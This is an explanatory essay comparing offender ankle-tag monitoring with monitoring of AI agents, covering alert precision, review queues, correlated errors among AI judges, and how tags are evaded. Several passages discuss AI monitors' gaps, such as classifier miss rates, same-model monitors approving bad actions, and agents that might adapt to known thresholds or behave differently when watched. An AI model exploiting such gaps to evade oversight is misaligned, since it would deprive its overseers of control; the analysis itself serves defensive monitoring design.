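# What the electronic monitoring of offenders suggests for monitoring AI agents

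## How offender tracking works and how it compares with monitoring AI agents

Electronic monitoring, or tagging, uses a device to check remotely whether a person is keeping to conditions set by a court, prison or immigration authority. The device is a tag, usually strapped to the ankle, that reports whether the wearer is at home, where they have been, or whether they have drunk alcohol. Courts, prisons and probation services have used tags since the 1980s. England and Wales have had a tagging service since 1999, and the government regards it as a cost-effective alternative to prison. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report to Parliament by the public spending watchdog, puts the average cost at £4,900 per person per year, excluding police and court spending.

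Companies that run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, have started to build similar monitoring systems. Software monitors the agent and raises an alert when the agent may have broken a rule. Someone then has to decide whether the alert matters and act on it if it does. Tagging agencies have been assessing and responding to alerts for four decades, with very mixed results, and have left records of that work.

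### Who wears a tag

In June 2026, 27,847 people were subject to electronic monitoring in England and Wales, over 2,300 more than a year earlier, according to the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, an inspection of how police and probation services use tags. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* has since revised the June count to 27,861 and puts the figure for the end of September at 27,496. Part of the fall from a spring peak of 28,847 came from correcting records. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* attributes the June drop to a review in which officials closed expired orders that were still live on the supplier's database and had been included in the official count.

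The word "offender" describes many tag wearers only loosely. In September, 9,060 wearers (33%) were on court bail, waiting for a hearing or a trial, and many of them had not been convicted of the offence in question. Another 4,041 were on immigration bail. People released from prison were the largest group, at 10,290, and 4,003 people wore a tag as part of a community or suspended sentence. The remaining wearers, about a hundred, were "specials", a category that includes some of the highest-risk offenders and people under terrorism prevention measures.

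The United States has no equally good count. The Vera Institute of Justice's *People on Electronic Monitoring* estimated that 254,700 adults were under some form of monitoring in 2021, about 150,700 through the criminal legal system and the rest through the immigration authorities. The institute had to gather data from agencies in all 50 states because the country has no national survey or reporting requirement.

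### What the tags sense

The radio-frequency tag is the simplest kind. It exchanges a signal with a base unit in the wearer's home, and the base unit passes the result to a monitoring centre. If the tag is out of range during curfew hours, the software raises an alert. The system cannot show where wearers are when they are away from home, and it records a wearer who commits an offence at home as compliant.

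A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile phone network. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026) says this can be used to enforce exclusion zones, which the wearer must not enter, to check attendance at appointments, and to keep a trail of the wearer's movements. One tag can cover several conditions at once. It cannot show what the wearer is doing at a place, or with whom. An exclusion zone around a former partner's house does not protect that partner elsewhere, which is one reason the prison and probation service plans tags that could detect when a wearer comes near a victim. GPS tags also need regular charging, and if the battery runs out, the monitoring centre receives no position.

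Alcohol tags test the wearer's sweat. Courts in England and Wales can ban an offender from drinking for up to 120 days and use the tag to check compliance. Alcohol takes time to reach the skin, so the tag detects drinking only after a delay. The alcohol reading alone doesn't show where the wearer is. A fourth device, used only in immigration cases, is carried instead of worn, and the person periodically confirms their identity on it with a biometric check.

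At the end of March 2026, 57% of monitored people in England and Wales had a location device, worn or carried, 31% had a radio-frequency tag and 18% had an alcohol tag. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people have two devices. American counties buy similar equipment. *Pretrial Services Supervision Electronic Monitoring Unit*, a page from Oakland County, Michigan, lists GPS, sweat-based alcohol tags and portable alcohol testers.

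With every type, it is important to distinguish alerts from breaches. An alert is an automatic signal that the wearer may have broken a rule or the equipment may have failed, while a breach is an actual failure to comply with a condition. A monitoring centre's work is mostly determining which alerts are breaches.

### From order to penalty

Suppose a court in England releases a defendant on bail until his trial, on condition that he stays at home from 7pm to 7am and wears a radio-frequency tag. Court staff type up the order, often during the hearing, and send it to Serco, the private company contracted to fit tags and monitor wearers. A second company, Allied Universal, supplies the tags and the monitoring system, and HM Prison and Probation Service oversees both companies. Serco's target is to try twice to fit the tag by midnight on the day after the order arrives. If the defendant is out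 both times, or refuses the tag, he remains unmonitored.

Suppose the fitting succeeds and, a week later, he is out at nine in the evening. The base unit loses contact with the tag, and an alert appears at Serco's 24-hour monitoring centre, where staff must review every alert. If it looks like a real breach, Serco notifies the police and follows up with a "breach pack" of the documents and evidence an official needs to take action. The contract allows the pack to arrive 29 to 53 hours after the breach.

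This step is escalation, which means passing an alert to someone with the authority to act on it. Serco has no such authority over a man on court bail. The police do, and they are supposed to assess the information, decide on a response and tell Serco what they decided. The National Audit Office found that they have no target for how quickly to do this and no agreed way of choosing which cases come first, so forces can set their own thresholds. London's Metropolitan Police is running a pilot in which officers still review curfew and battery breaches of under an hour but act on them only if the wearer is a particular risk to the public, according to Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. If officers arrest the defendant, he goes back to court, which can renew his bail on the same conditions, change the conditions or send him to prison to await trial.

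If the same man had been wearing the tag after release from prison, the breach pack would have gone to a probation officer, who could talk to him, adjust his conditions, formally warn him or start his recall to prison. In an immigration case, it would have gone to the Home Office. Serco's contract requires a faster response for the specials. No single body is responsible for the whole process, and the National Audit Office blames this for problems that persist between organisations.

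In the United States the arrangements vary by county. Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, publishes more than most, though its programme is far from typical in size, with 3,048 people on it in May (Baichwal, 2026, *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL*). A judge orders monitoring as a condition of release before trial, and the court's probation department runs the programme. *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident*, from the Circuit Court of Cook County, explains that a monitoring centre reviews all alerts first and that the officers who supervise defendants have no power of arrest. Under the procedure described by the Circuit Court of Cook County (2026), probation staff then judge whether the alert reflects a major violation, a device fault or an emergency. If the violation is real and major, they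 file a report with the court. A judge then leaves things as they are, adds conditions or issues a warrant, which law enforcement officers carry out. A judge therefore sees the case before anyone makes an arrest, whereas in England the police deal with a defendant on bail before the court does.

Smaller counties go through much the same sequence, often with a state office doing part of the work. The Office of Statewide Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Supervision* describes one that supervises defendants in 83 of Illinois's 102 counties and reports their compliance to the courts. In New Mexico, local staff watch GPS tags during office hours, and in some districts a central unit takes over at night and on weekends. That unit investigates alerts and asks on-call judges for warrants, according to the New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts' *AOC Electronic Monitoring & Supervision Unit*.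 Some places have no night cover at all. FOX 26 Houston's *Harris County electronic monitoring program doesn't track defendants who become fugitives* reported that nobody in the Texas county watches for tag removals around the clock.

### AI agents and their monitors

Most AI agents today consist of a large language model and a layer of ordinary software around it. A person gives the agent a task, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model writes text that includes a request to, for example, open a file, run a command or send a message. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. This loop may run for a few steps or many thousands before the task is finished.

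The monitor is the software and people that watch this loop and raise alerts. It can see the agent's actions, since each one passes through the surrounding software as a written request. It can also see logs, the records that computers keep of file changes, logins and network connections, which are useful because they do not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. With many models, it can also see the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. An offender's tag provides nothing comparable to this reasoning. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, though, and a monitor that relied on it alone would be unreliable.

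Another AI model or a simple filter usually reviews this material first, because agents produce far more text than people could read. Alerts above some threshold go to a person. Depending on the setting, that may be an on-call engineer, someone on the security team at the company that built or runs the agent, or the user who set the task and has to click "approve" or "deny".

| Stage | Tagging | AI agent | Main difference |
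|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Court, prison or immigration authority orders conditions for one person | Developer, operator and user set permissions and instructions | One set of permissions can cover thousands of agents |
| Fitting | Staff attach a tag to the wearer | Engineers connect the monitor to the software around the model | An agent cannot be out when the fitter calls |
| Sensing | Presence, location or alcohol | Actions, logs and written reasoning | The record of an agent is far fuller |
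| First review | Monitoring-centre or probation staff | Usually an AI model or filter | Software can read every entry |
| Escalation | Notice to police, probation or a judge | Alert to an engineer, security team or user | Often stays within one company |
| Decision | Police, probation officer or judge | Operator, developer or user | No court stands between alert and action |
| Penalty | Warning, tighter conditions or custody | Halted task, withdrawn access or retraining | An agent has no liberty to lose |

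### Where the comparison strains

The biggest difference is that a tag can report that its wearer has left the house but cannot stop them from leaving. The authorities can respond only afterwards, so tagging has to work largely through deterrence, meaning that wearers comply because they expect a penalty if they don't. Software can block an AI agent's action before it happens. For example, an agent's command to delete a file has no effect until the software around the model runs it, so a monitor placed at that point can hold the command until someone has checked it. A slow reviewer then delays the work, but the file is safe in the meantime.

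However, holding an agent's actions for review delays honest work, and operators who want the agent to be fast will be tempted to hold as few as possible. Many monitors only read the record after the agent has acted. They are in much the same position as Serco, so the experience of tagging offenders applies more directly to them than to monitors that can hold actions.

Speed makes this worse. Someone breaking a curfew needs minutes or hours to do anything serious, while an agent can run a long series of commands in the time it takes an engineer to find a laptop. Agents also come in copies. Two wearers who face the same tag will differ in temper, skill and circumstances, but a thousand copies of one model share their habits, and a gap in the monitor that one copy slips through is probably open to the rest. (Copying helps the watchers too. They can put the same agent through the same test a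 thousand times before they trust it with anything, which no probation service can do with a person.)

Penalties also differ. A wearer can lose freedom, a job or a home, but it is far from clear that halting an agent's task is a loss to the agent that would shape its behaviour beforehand. Retraining does change behaviour, but by altering the model, which requires no threat. Wearers also have rights, and some of the delay between alert and penalty in tagging exists because a judge ought to hear the case before someone goes to prison. Nobody owes an AI agent a hearing before pausing it, so delays of that sort should not count as evidence that AI monitors will be slow.

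### Which lessons can carry over

Given these differences, it helps to sort findings about tagging by whether they depend on the device, the wearer's motives, or the organisation doing the monitoring.

Most findings about the tracking device don't apply to AI agents. Cook County classes a wearer as absent without leave if the tag's battery runs out or the tag loses contact, as well as when the wearer is outside the home zone for three hours or more during curfew. How often batteries run out doesn't matter for monitoring AI agents, but any monitor needs a rule for what to do when data stop arriving, which can happen because of a fault or evasion.

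Findings about offenders' motives apply least well to AI agents. If tags keep some people from offending, it might be because they fear prison, feel shame in front of neighbours, or want to stay at home with their children. An AI agent may behave differently when it is monitored, but evidence for that has to come from experiments on agents rather than from findings about human fear or shame.

Findings about the organisation that does the monitoring are the most likely to apply to AI agents, because that part of the system is nearly the same in both cases. People with limited time work through a list of alerts and pass some of them to other people who also have limited time. In Cook County, for example, an absence had to last at least 48 hours to count as a major violation until January 2026, when the court cut the threshold to three hours and extended judges' reviews to weekends. Reported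 absences then rose. The Circuit Court of Cook County attributes the rise to better detection, since its equipment supplier recorded no matching increase in alarms. The court has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, the number of reported violations changed because the rules did, while the wearers behaved much as before. A company that counts incidents among its AI agents could produce the same jump by changing a threshold.

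Even this similarity weakens as AI models take over reading the logs. A model can read the ten-thousandth entry as closely as the first, so findings about tired or bored staff may not apply to it. But people still choose the alert threshold, and the most important alerts still go to a person who has other work to do.

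## The arithmetic of rare events and alert queues

The share of a monitor's alerts that are worth reading depends on the monitor's accuracy, and even more on how rare breaches are. Alcohol tags are a useful example because researchers have tested them against known drinking. *Accuracy of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a review of such tests, describes one in which an ankle tag detected 98.6% of the cases where someone had drunk at least one beer and cleared 95% of the cases where they had not.

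Suppose the same rates held in everyday use, and that wearers under a drinking ban drink on one day in a hundred. Over 10,000 days, the tag would catch about 99 of the 100 drinking days. It would also raise alerts on 5% of the 9,900 sober days, which is 495 false alerts. Only about 17% of alerts would be true. If people who drink every other day wore the same tag, 95% of its alerts would be true.

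### From base rate to precision

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all monitored events that are actual breaches. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of breaches that raise an alert, and the false-alert rate, *f*, is the share of harmless events that raise one. (The false-alert rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. The tag above has a false-alert rate of 5%, yet 83% of its alerts are false.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working back from a piece of evidence to the probability of its cause, then gives the precision, or the share of alerts that are true:

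precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A hypothetical company's AI agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions, so it raises nine or ten true alerts a day. The rest of its alerts are false, and their number depends on the false-alert rate.

| False-alert rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Review time a day, at three minutes each |
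|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 5.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 hour |

At a 1% false-alert rate, the company would need more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts and reading only alerts to find those nine or ten harmful actions. Perfect detection would add half a true alert a day and barely change the workload.

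*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the odds that an alert is true as the odds of a breach before the alert, multiplied by *d*/*f*. In the first row, *d*/*f* is 95, so the alert is strong evidence. But the odds of harm were about 1 to 100,000 before the alert, so they are still only about 1 to 1,050 after it.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common an event is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. The classic account of it in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which deals with software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. For two thirds of its alerts to be true, even software that caught every one of those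 traces could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it caught only 70% of the traces at that same false-alert rate, 58% of its alerts would still be true. If it caught them all but flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be.

In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several systems had false-alert rates ten to a thousand times too high. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors of unusual activity still had rates of around 1 in 100, and only rarely 1 in 1,000 (the top two rows of the table).

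### Why test scores look better

Developers usually test a monitor on data in which breaches are common, since a realistic test would need an enormous number of harmless cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of software meant to spot compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Bad cases made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

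They then worked out how several detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One scored agents' sessions by which tools the agent used and by features such as the session's length. Given one hijacked and one harmless session, it ranked the hijacked one higher about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

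This detector raised alerts on 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but on 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen because they are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual but legitimate work should expect more false alerts than it would see in a test on routine tasks.

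A more capable model can improve precision, but not always. Abbasi and colleagues also tried a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On one set of test sessions, again with 2% hijacked, the monitor's precision was 9.6% with an open Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On another set, precision was slightly higher with Llama, at 7.3% compared with 5.4% for Claude.

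*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results. In its data from agents doing airline and retail tasks, 87% of runs failed, and nearly all of the detector's flags were correct. At a false-alert rate of 10%, the share of flags that were correct would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

Published rates are also hard to compare because some count sessions and others count single actions. If errors were independent, a false-alert rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false alert in 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions.

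### Waiting for review

Even a team with enough time to review every alert will leave some waiting, because alerts arrive unevenly. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of three minutes per alert, giving a capacity of 20 alerts an hour. In the simplest standard queueing model, alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times vary randomly around their average. The mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours, with both counted per hour.

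| Alerts an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to finish an alert | Mean number of unfinished alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |
| Over 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 18 to 19 alerts an hour adds about 6% to the work but doubles the mean delay, because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. Ten quiet minutes at noon don't help when six alerts arrive together at one o'clock, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little slack to clear them before the next cluster. Some delays are also much longer than the mean. At 19 alerts an hour, handled in order of arrival, one alert in twenty takes three hours or more to clear.

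Changing the order in which a reviewer reads alerts does not shorten the average wait. Virtamo's lecture notes, *Queueing Theory*, show that the mean time is the same whether the reviewer takes the oldest or the newest alert first. Putting the most alarming alerts first gets those read sooner but makes the others wait longer, so it is worth doing only if the monitor can identify which alerts are serious.

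More careful review also delays every other task in the queue, an effect included in *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output. In the example here, with 18 alerts an hour, spending just fifteen more seconds on each would raise the mean delay from 30 minutes to over two hours.

At a 1% false-alert rate, the invented company receives 417 alerts an hour around the clock, and 21 reviewers on duty at once would barely keep up. At 0.1%, it receives 42 an hour. Two reviewers would fall behind by about 50 alerts every day, while three sharing one queue would finish the average alert less than five minutes after it arrived.

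Whether five minutes is fast enough depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time during which someone can still reverse the action. If the wait is longer, human review is pointless. The framework requires the system to refuse the action by default when no reviewer can reach it in time. It also treats the rule for escalating alerts and the number of reviewers as one decision, since sending more alerts to people helps only if there are enough reviewers to handle them.

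Real alerts are more likely to come in bursts than the model assumes. Copies of one agent may all run into the same unusual file within minutes, and a fault in the monitor can cause a flood of alerts by itself. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators that check the output of an education company's AI tools. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one evaluator, the share of answers passing its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse. A review team staffed for the usual 3% failure rate would have faced nearly thirty times as many alerts.

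### Raising the threshold

Many monitors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the monitor also misses harmful actions that score just below it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures on this trade-off. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode an AI classifier, instead of a person, checks potentially damaging actions before they run. A quick first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. The harmful actions came from real sessions, and there were only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about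 10% to 30%.

At those rates, the invented company would get about 85,000 false alerts a day with the first stage alone and 4,000 with both stages. Daily review time would fall from 4,250 hours to 200, but the monitor would miss roughly one more of the ten harmful actions each day. That extra miss is acceptable if a typical harmful action deletes a test file, but not if it wipes a customer database. It makes sense to set a lower alert threshold for actions that could do lasting damage and accept more false alerts for them.

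A false alert also matters less if it doesn't go straight to a person. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another route, and the user becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry by the agent instead of taking three minutes of someone's attention. A tagging service can't handle false alerts this way because it can't block anything.

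Tagging agencies often use time as their threshold. Cook County's old 48-hour threshold for major violations spared staff from dealing with a great many short absences, but it would have missed any offence committed during one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond to an alert in computer security. Its reasoning is that when very few users are intruders, acting on every alert costs too much, but ignoring alerts makes the system useless.

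### When two checks make the same mistakes

A second check can also reduce false alerts. If it reviews only the alerts from the first check, it can discard false ones but can't catch a harmful action that the first check missed. The second stage in Claude Code worked this way, so it could add misses but not prevent any. If both checks review every action and either can raise an alert, the second can catch what the first misses, but it adds false alerts of its own.

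How much a second check adds depends on how often it misses the same harmful actions as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Between these cases, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9 percentage points times the correlation between their errors.

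AI models' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, 6% of the harmful actions in the example above would get past both checks, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. In a separate group of ten weaker judges, the errors were less correlated, but the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

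Having several models vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though for almost every question, at least one model gave the right answer.

Repeating a check with the same model removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Rohlfs and colleagues had the same model judge an answer up to five times and raised an alert only if every run failed it. They also chose a suitable model for each evaluator and told the evaluators to fail only clear, serious problems. On their benchmark, precision rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002 alerts) to 49% (43 of 88). The evaluators still caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but the team had made those failures deliberately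 obvious, so the result is little evidence of how well the method catches subtle ones. One evaluator, which looked for incomplete answers, still raised 20 alerts on which all five runs agreed, and all 20 were false.

A human reviewer can also miss the same dangerous actions that an AI monitor misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%. If their errors had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for auto mode, but the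 overlap between the testers' misses and the classifier's does not depend on which of the two is better.

Monitoring is also riskier when the monitor and the agent are similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake, and tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider. A monitor built on the agent's own model may therefore approve an action for the same bad reason the agent chose it.

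Different kinds of evidence should help more than extra opinions on the same evidence. Two GPS tags on one ankle will both lose their signal in the same basement, but a base unit in the home may still pick up a radio-frequency tag there. Similarly, one check on an AI agent could read the agent's requests while another reads independent logs of which files changed. Another possibility is to mix models of different strengths. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, though on one of two test sets a vote of three leading models was still more accurate.

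### Choosing a threshold without knowing the base rate

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle, which is the most practical approach for someone running a monitor. Because alerts wait in a queue, the threshold also has to keep the wait short enough for reviewers to reach an action while it can still be reversed. If a threshold that meets both limits would miss too many of the worst actions, the operator needs more reviewers or has to block those actions outright.

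To predict precision, though, the operator needs a base rate, and there is no good estimate for AI agents. Axelsson's figures for break-ins were assumptions, and Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small but unknown share of sessions. Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the rate. At ten harmful actions in a million, the invented company would have to spend 15,000 hours reviewing 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding even one that was harmful. The base rate also changes. If a new version of the agent improved, taking one harmful action a day instead of ten, the monitor would look worse because its precision would fall by about 90%.

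Tagging is different here because breaches of tag conditions are much less rare. In Baichwal's count for Cook County, 8% of people on monitoring were absent without leave, although that category includes cases where the tag's battery was flat. Tagging staff therefore deal with many alerts that are true but minor, as well as false ones, and precision figures from tagging can't simply be applied to AI agents.

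In the queue model, a reviewer spends three minutes on each alert, at any hour, and never dismisses a true one. Real reviewers may well get worse as false alerts accumulate. Axelsson suspected that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alerts were false, but had no experiments from computer security to base this on.

The formula also assumes a fixed detection rate, which is doubtful when those being monitored know the threshold. Wearers who learn that the police rarely act on short curfew breaches have a reason to keep their absences short, and a capable AI agent might adapt similarly. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Even without deliberate adaptation, tests can overstate detection rates. In the largest evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, the rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to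 the detectors.

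## Equipment tests and coverage counts: how tracking is evaded or fails

A monitor can detect a breach only if its equipment works and is worn by the person who commits it. Tagging agencies have checked the equipment by cutting, dropping and soaking tags to see whether they send the right alerts. Checking coverage means comparing the people who should be wearing a tag with those who have a working one, which has proved surprisingly difficult.

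### Straps that are easy to cut

A tamper-resistant device is hard to remove, disable or alter, while a tamper-evident device leaves a reliable sign if someone does so. A safe is tamper-resistant, and the foil seal on a pill bottle is tamper-evident because it tears easily and can't be put back.

Many ankle tags rely on being tamper-evident. The Los Angeles Times' *Paroled sex offenders disarming tracking devices* (2013) describes California's GPS tags as easy to cut off. Their rubber straps contain fibre-optic cable, and the tag raises an alert when the cable breaks. A strap that nobody could cut would be dangerous in a medical emergency, but with a weak strap, monitoring depends on how people respond to the alert. In Syracuse, New York, federal officers missed the alert set off when a defendant removed his tag, according to the Associated Press' *AP Impact* (2013).

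### The American equipment standard

The US National Institute of Justice's voluntary *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016) requires tags to be easy to cut off. A tester fastens the tag to a plastic pipe and tries to cut it off with medical shears, and the tag fails if this takes more than a minute.

If a wearer cuts the strap, the tag must log a tamper event within five seconds and report it to the data centre within three minutes. The strap must withstand a pull of 245 newtons, about the weight of 25 kilograms, without coming off or stretching by more than 5% (10% for straps that don't adjust in steps). If a harder pull detaches or overstretches it, the tag must raise an alert. The strap is therefore tamper-resistant up to 245 newtons, enough to stop a wearer from slipping out of it unnoticed, and tamper-evident above that force.

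The system must also raise an alert when the tag can't work out its position or has been out of contact for at least an hour. A low-battery alert must reach the wearer before the battery is flat, and no later than it reaches the data centre. The tag must be able to store ten days of unsent positions in memory that survives a flat battery. If only the phone connection failed, officers can later see where the wearer went.

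The standard doesn't require tags to recognise deliberate blocking or jamming of signals, so a tag can meet it without being able to distinguish a wearer who is blocking the signal from one who is in a basement. Suppliers that claim this optional ability must show that the tag raises an alert after about five minutes of interference, but not when the signal is simply missing. Even then, the blocking may also delay the alert until contact returns.

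The test conditions favour the tag. For the outdoor accuracy test, the tag sits on a pipe under an open sky with good phone coverage, and 90% of its recorded positions must be within 10 metres of its true location. The indoor test uses a mock single-storey house with no metal insulation and allows 30 metres. If a GPS tag fails either test during a space weather disturbance, the laboratory repeats the test. Many of the other tests use a single tag.

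### California's field tests

California's parole agents had already run a rougher test in 2011, when the state was choosing one supplier for a GPS contract worth more than $51 million over six years. A division of 3M, which already tracked about 4,000 people there, had made the lowest bid. Its rival, Satellite Tracking of People, tracked the rest. For a week, agents dropped both companies' tags four feet onto concrete, left them in a swimming pool for up to three hours, ran down their batteries, cut their straps, blocked their signals and took them out of satellite and phone coverage.

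The state rejected 3M's bid and, when the company protested, ran a second round of tests. It then reported that 3M's tags had failed 46 of 102 standards. Batteries died early, cases cracked, tamper alerts failed and some reported positions were off by up to three miles. A judge sealed the details at the state's request, but the Los Angeles Times reconstructed most of them from interviews and censored documents. kolimtiga (2013) reposted the newspaper's story as *Tests found major flaws in parolee GPS monitoring devices*.

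3M said that a quarter of the failures occurred because the state hadn't supplied the phone numbers for text alerts. Excluding those leaves about 34 failures, a third of the standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Alarming ankle monitor findings* reports that the tags also failed to record a position every minute, which 3M said happened only when testers were inside a building or airplane. That may excuse the manufacturer, but parolees also spend much of their time in buildings.

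The state was defending its choice of supplier, and the secrecy made its results hard to check. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules state GPS contract expansion violated bidding laws* (2013) reports that a judge upheld the rejection of 3M's bid but ruled that the state could not give 3M's existing work to the rival without competitive bidding, because its case fell "well short of an emergency". Officials said the replacement tags had largely solved the problems but refused to release the test data, so the published results don't show how much better those tags were.

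*Report on the Results of the CDCR Two-Piece GPS System Field Test* (Jannetta, Myers and colleagues, 2007) describes a more basic fault, found in an earlier 60-day trial in the state. The tags came in two parts, a small ankle cuff and a GPS unit that the parolee carried. The state dropped one of the four suppliers within two weeks because its cuff could come off without triggering an alarm. A parolee who left that cuff at home beside the GPS unit would have appeared to be at home.

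### How wearers escape monitoring

Evasion and equipment failure often look the same from the monitoring centre.

| Category | What the monitoring centre receives | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never fitted | Nothing from a tag | Wrong address, late order or no tags in stock |
| Removed | A tamper alert, if the sensor works | A worn strap that is still on the ankle |
| Signal lost | An alert for lost position or contact | A building, poor phone coverage or a fault |
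| Battery uncharged | A low-battery alert, then silence | No access to a socket, or a worn-out battery |
| Breached while the tag works | A curfew or zone alert, or nothing if the tag can't sense the breach | An error in the position or in the zone on file |
| Help from corrupt staff | Possibly nothing, or an alert that staff dismiss | A clerical mistake |

Tag removal is the easiest category to count, though the counts measure different things. The Los Angeles Times found that California issued more than 3,400 arrest warrants for tampering with GPS tags between October 2011 and February 2013. Prison Legal News reported that 80 people on probation in Los Angeles County removed their tags in 2013.

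Tamper alerts are far more common than removals. In the 2007 trial, the one-piece tags that California already used produced 0.61 strap alerts a day for every 20 parolees, or about one per parolee each month. Worn straps were a frequent cause. At that rate, the 7,900 people on GPS tags in California in 2013 would have set off about 240 strap alerts a day. The state was issuing about seven tampering warrants a day. The comparison is rough because the equipment changed between 2007 and 2013, but it suggests that only a few strap alerts in a hundred came from someone escaping.

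Lost signals are even weaker evidence of intent. Jannetta and colleagues found that both one-piece and two-piece tags were out of contact for an average of about eight minutes per parolee per day, usually because of poor phone coverage. That average includes a few very long gaps. With one-piece tags, gaps were rare but lasted 26 hours on average. The longest gap in the trial, nearly a week on a two-piece tag, happened because someone had started the unit incorrectly. Tags also lost their GPS signal indoors. Prison Legal News reports that a 2011 field test of California's tags found no signal 55% of the time.

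A lost-signal alert is weak evidence of evasion because a concrete wall can trigger the same alert as deliberate blocking. If a wearer loses the signal by accident once a day and blocks it deliberately once a year, about one alert in 366 is deliberate. To tell the two apart, an officer needs other evidence, such as where the signal was lost, whether it is always lost there, and what the stored positions show afterwards.

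Repeated alerts are better evidence of deliberate evasion than a single alert, but a forgetful person could also set them off. Some parolees in the 2007 trial left the GPS unit at home when they went to work, which triggered an alert. Jannetta and colleagues report that parole agents suspected some of testing the limits but couldn't be sure, and one parolee said a medical condition made him forgetful. The state revoked another parolee's parole after ten such alerts in 30 days.

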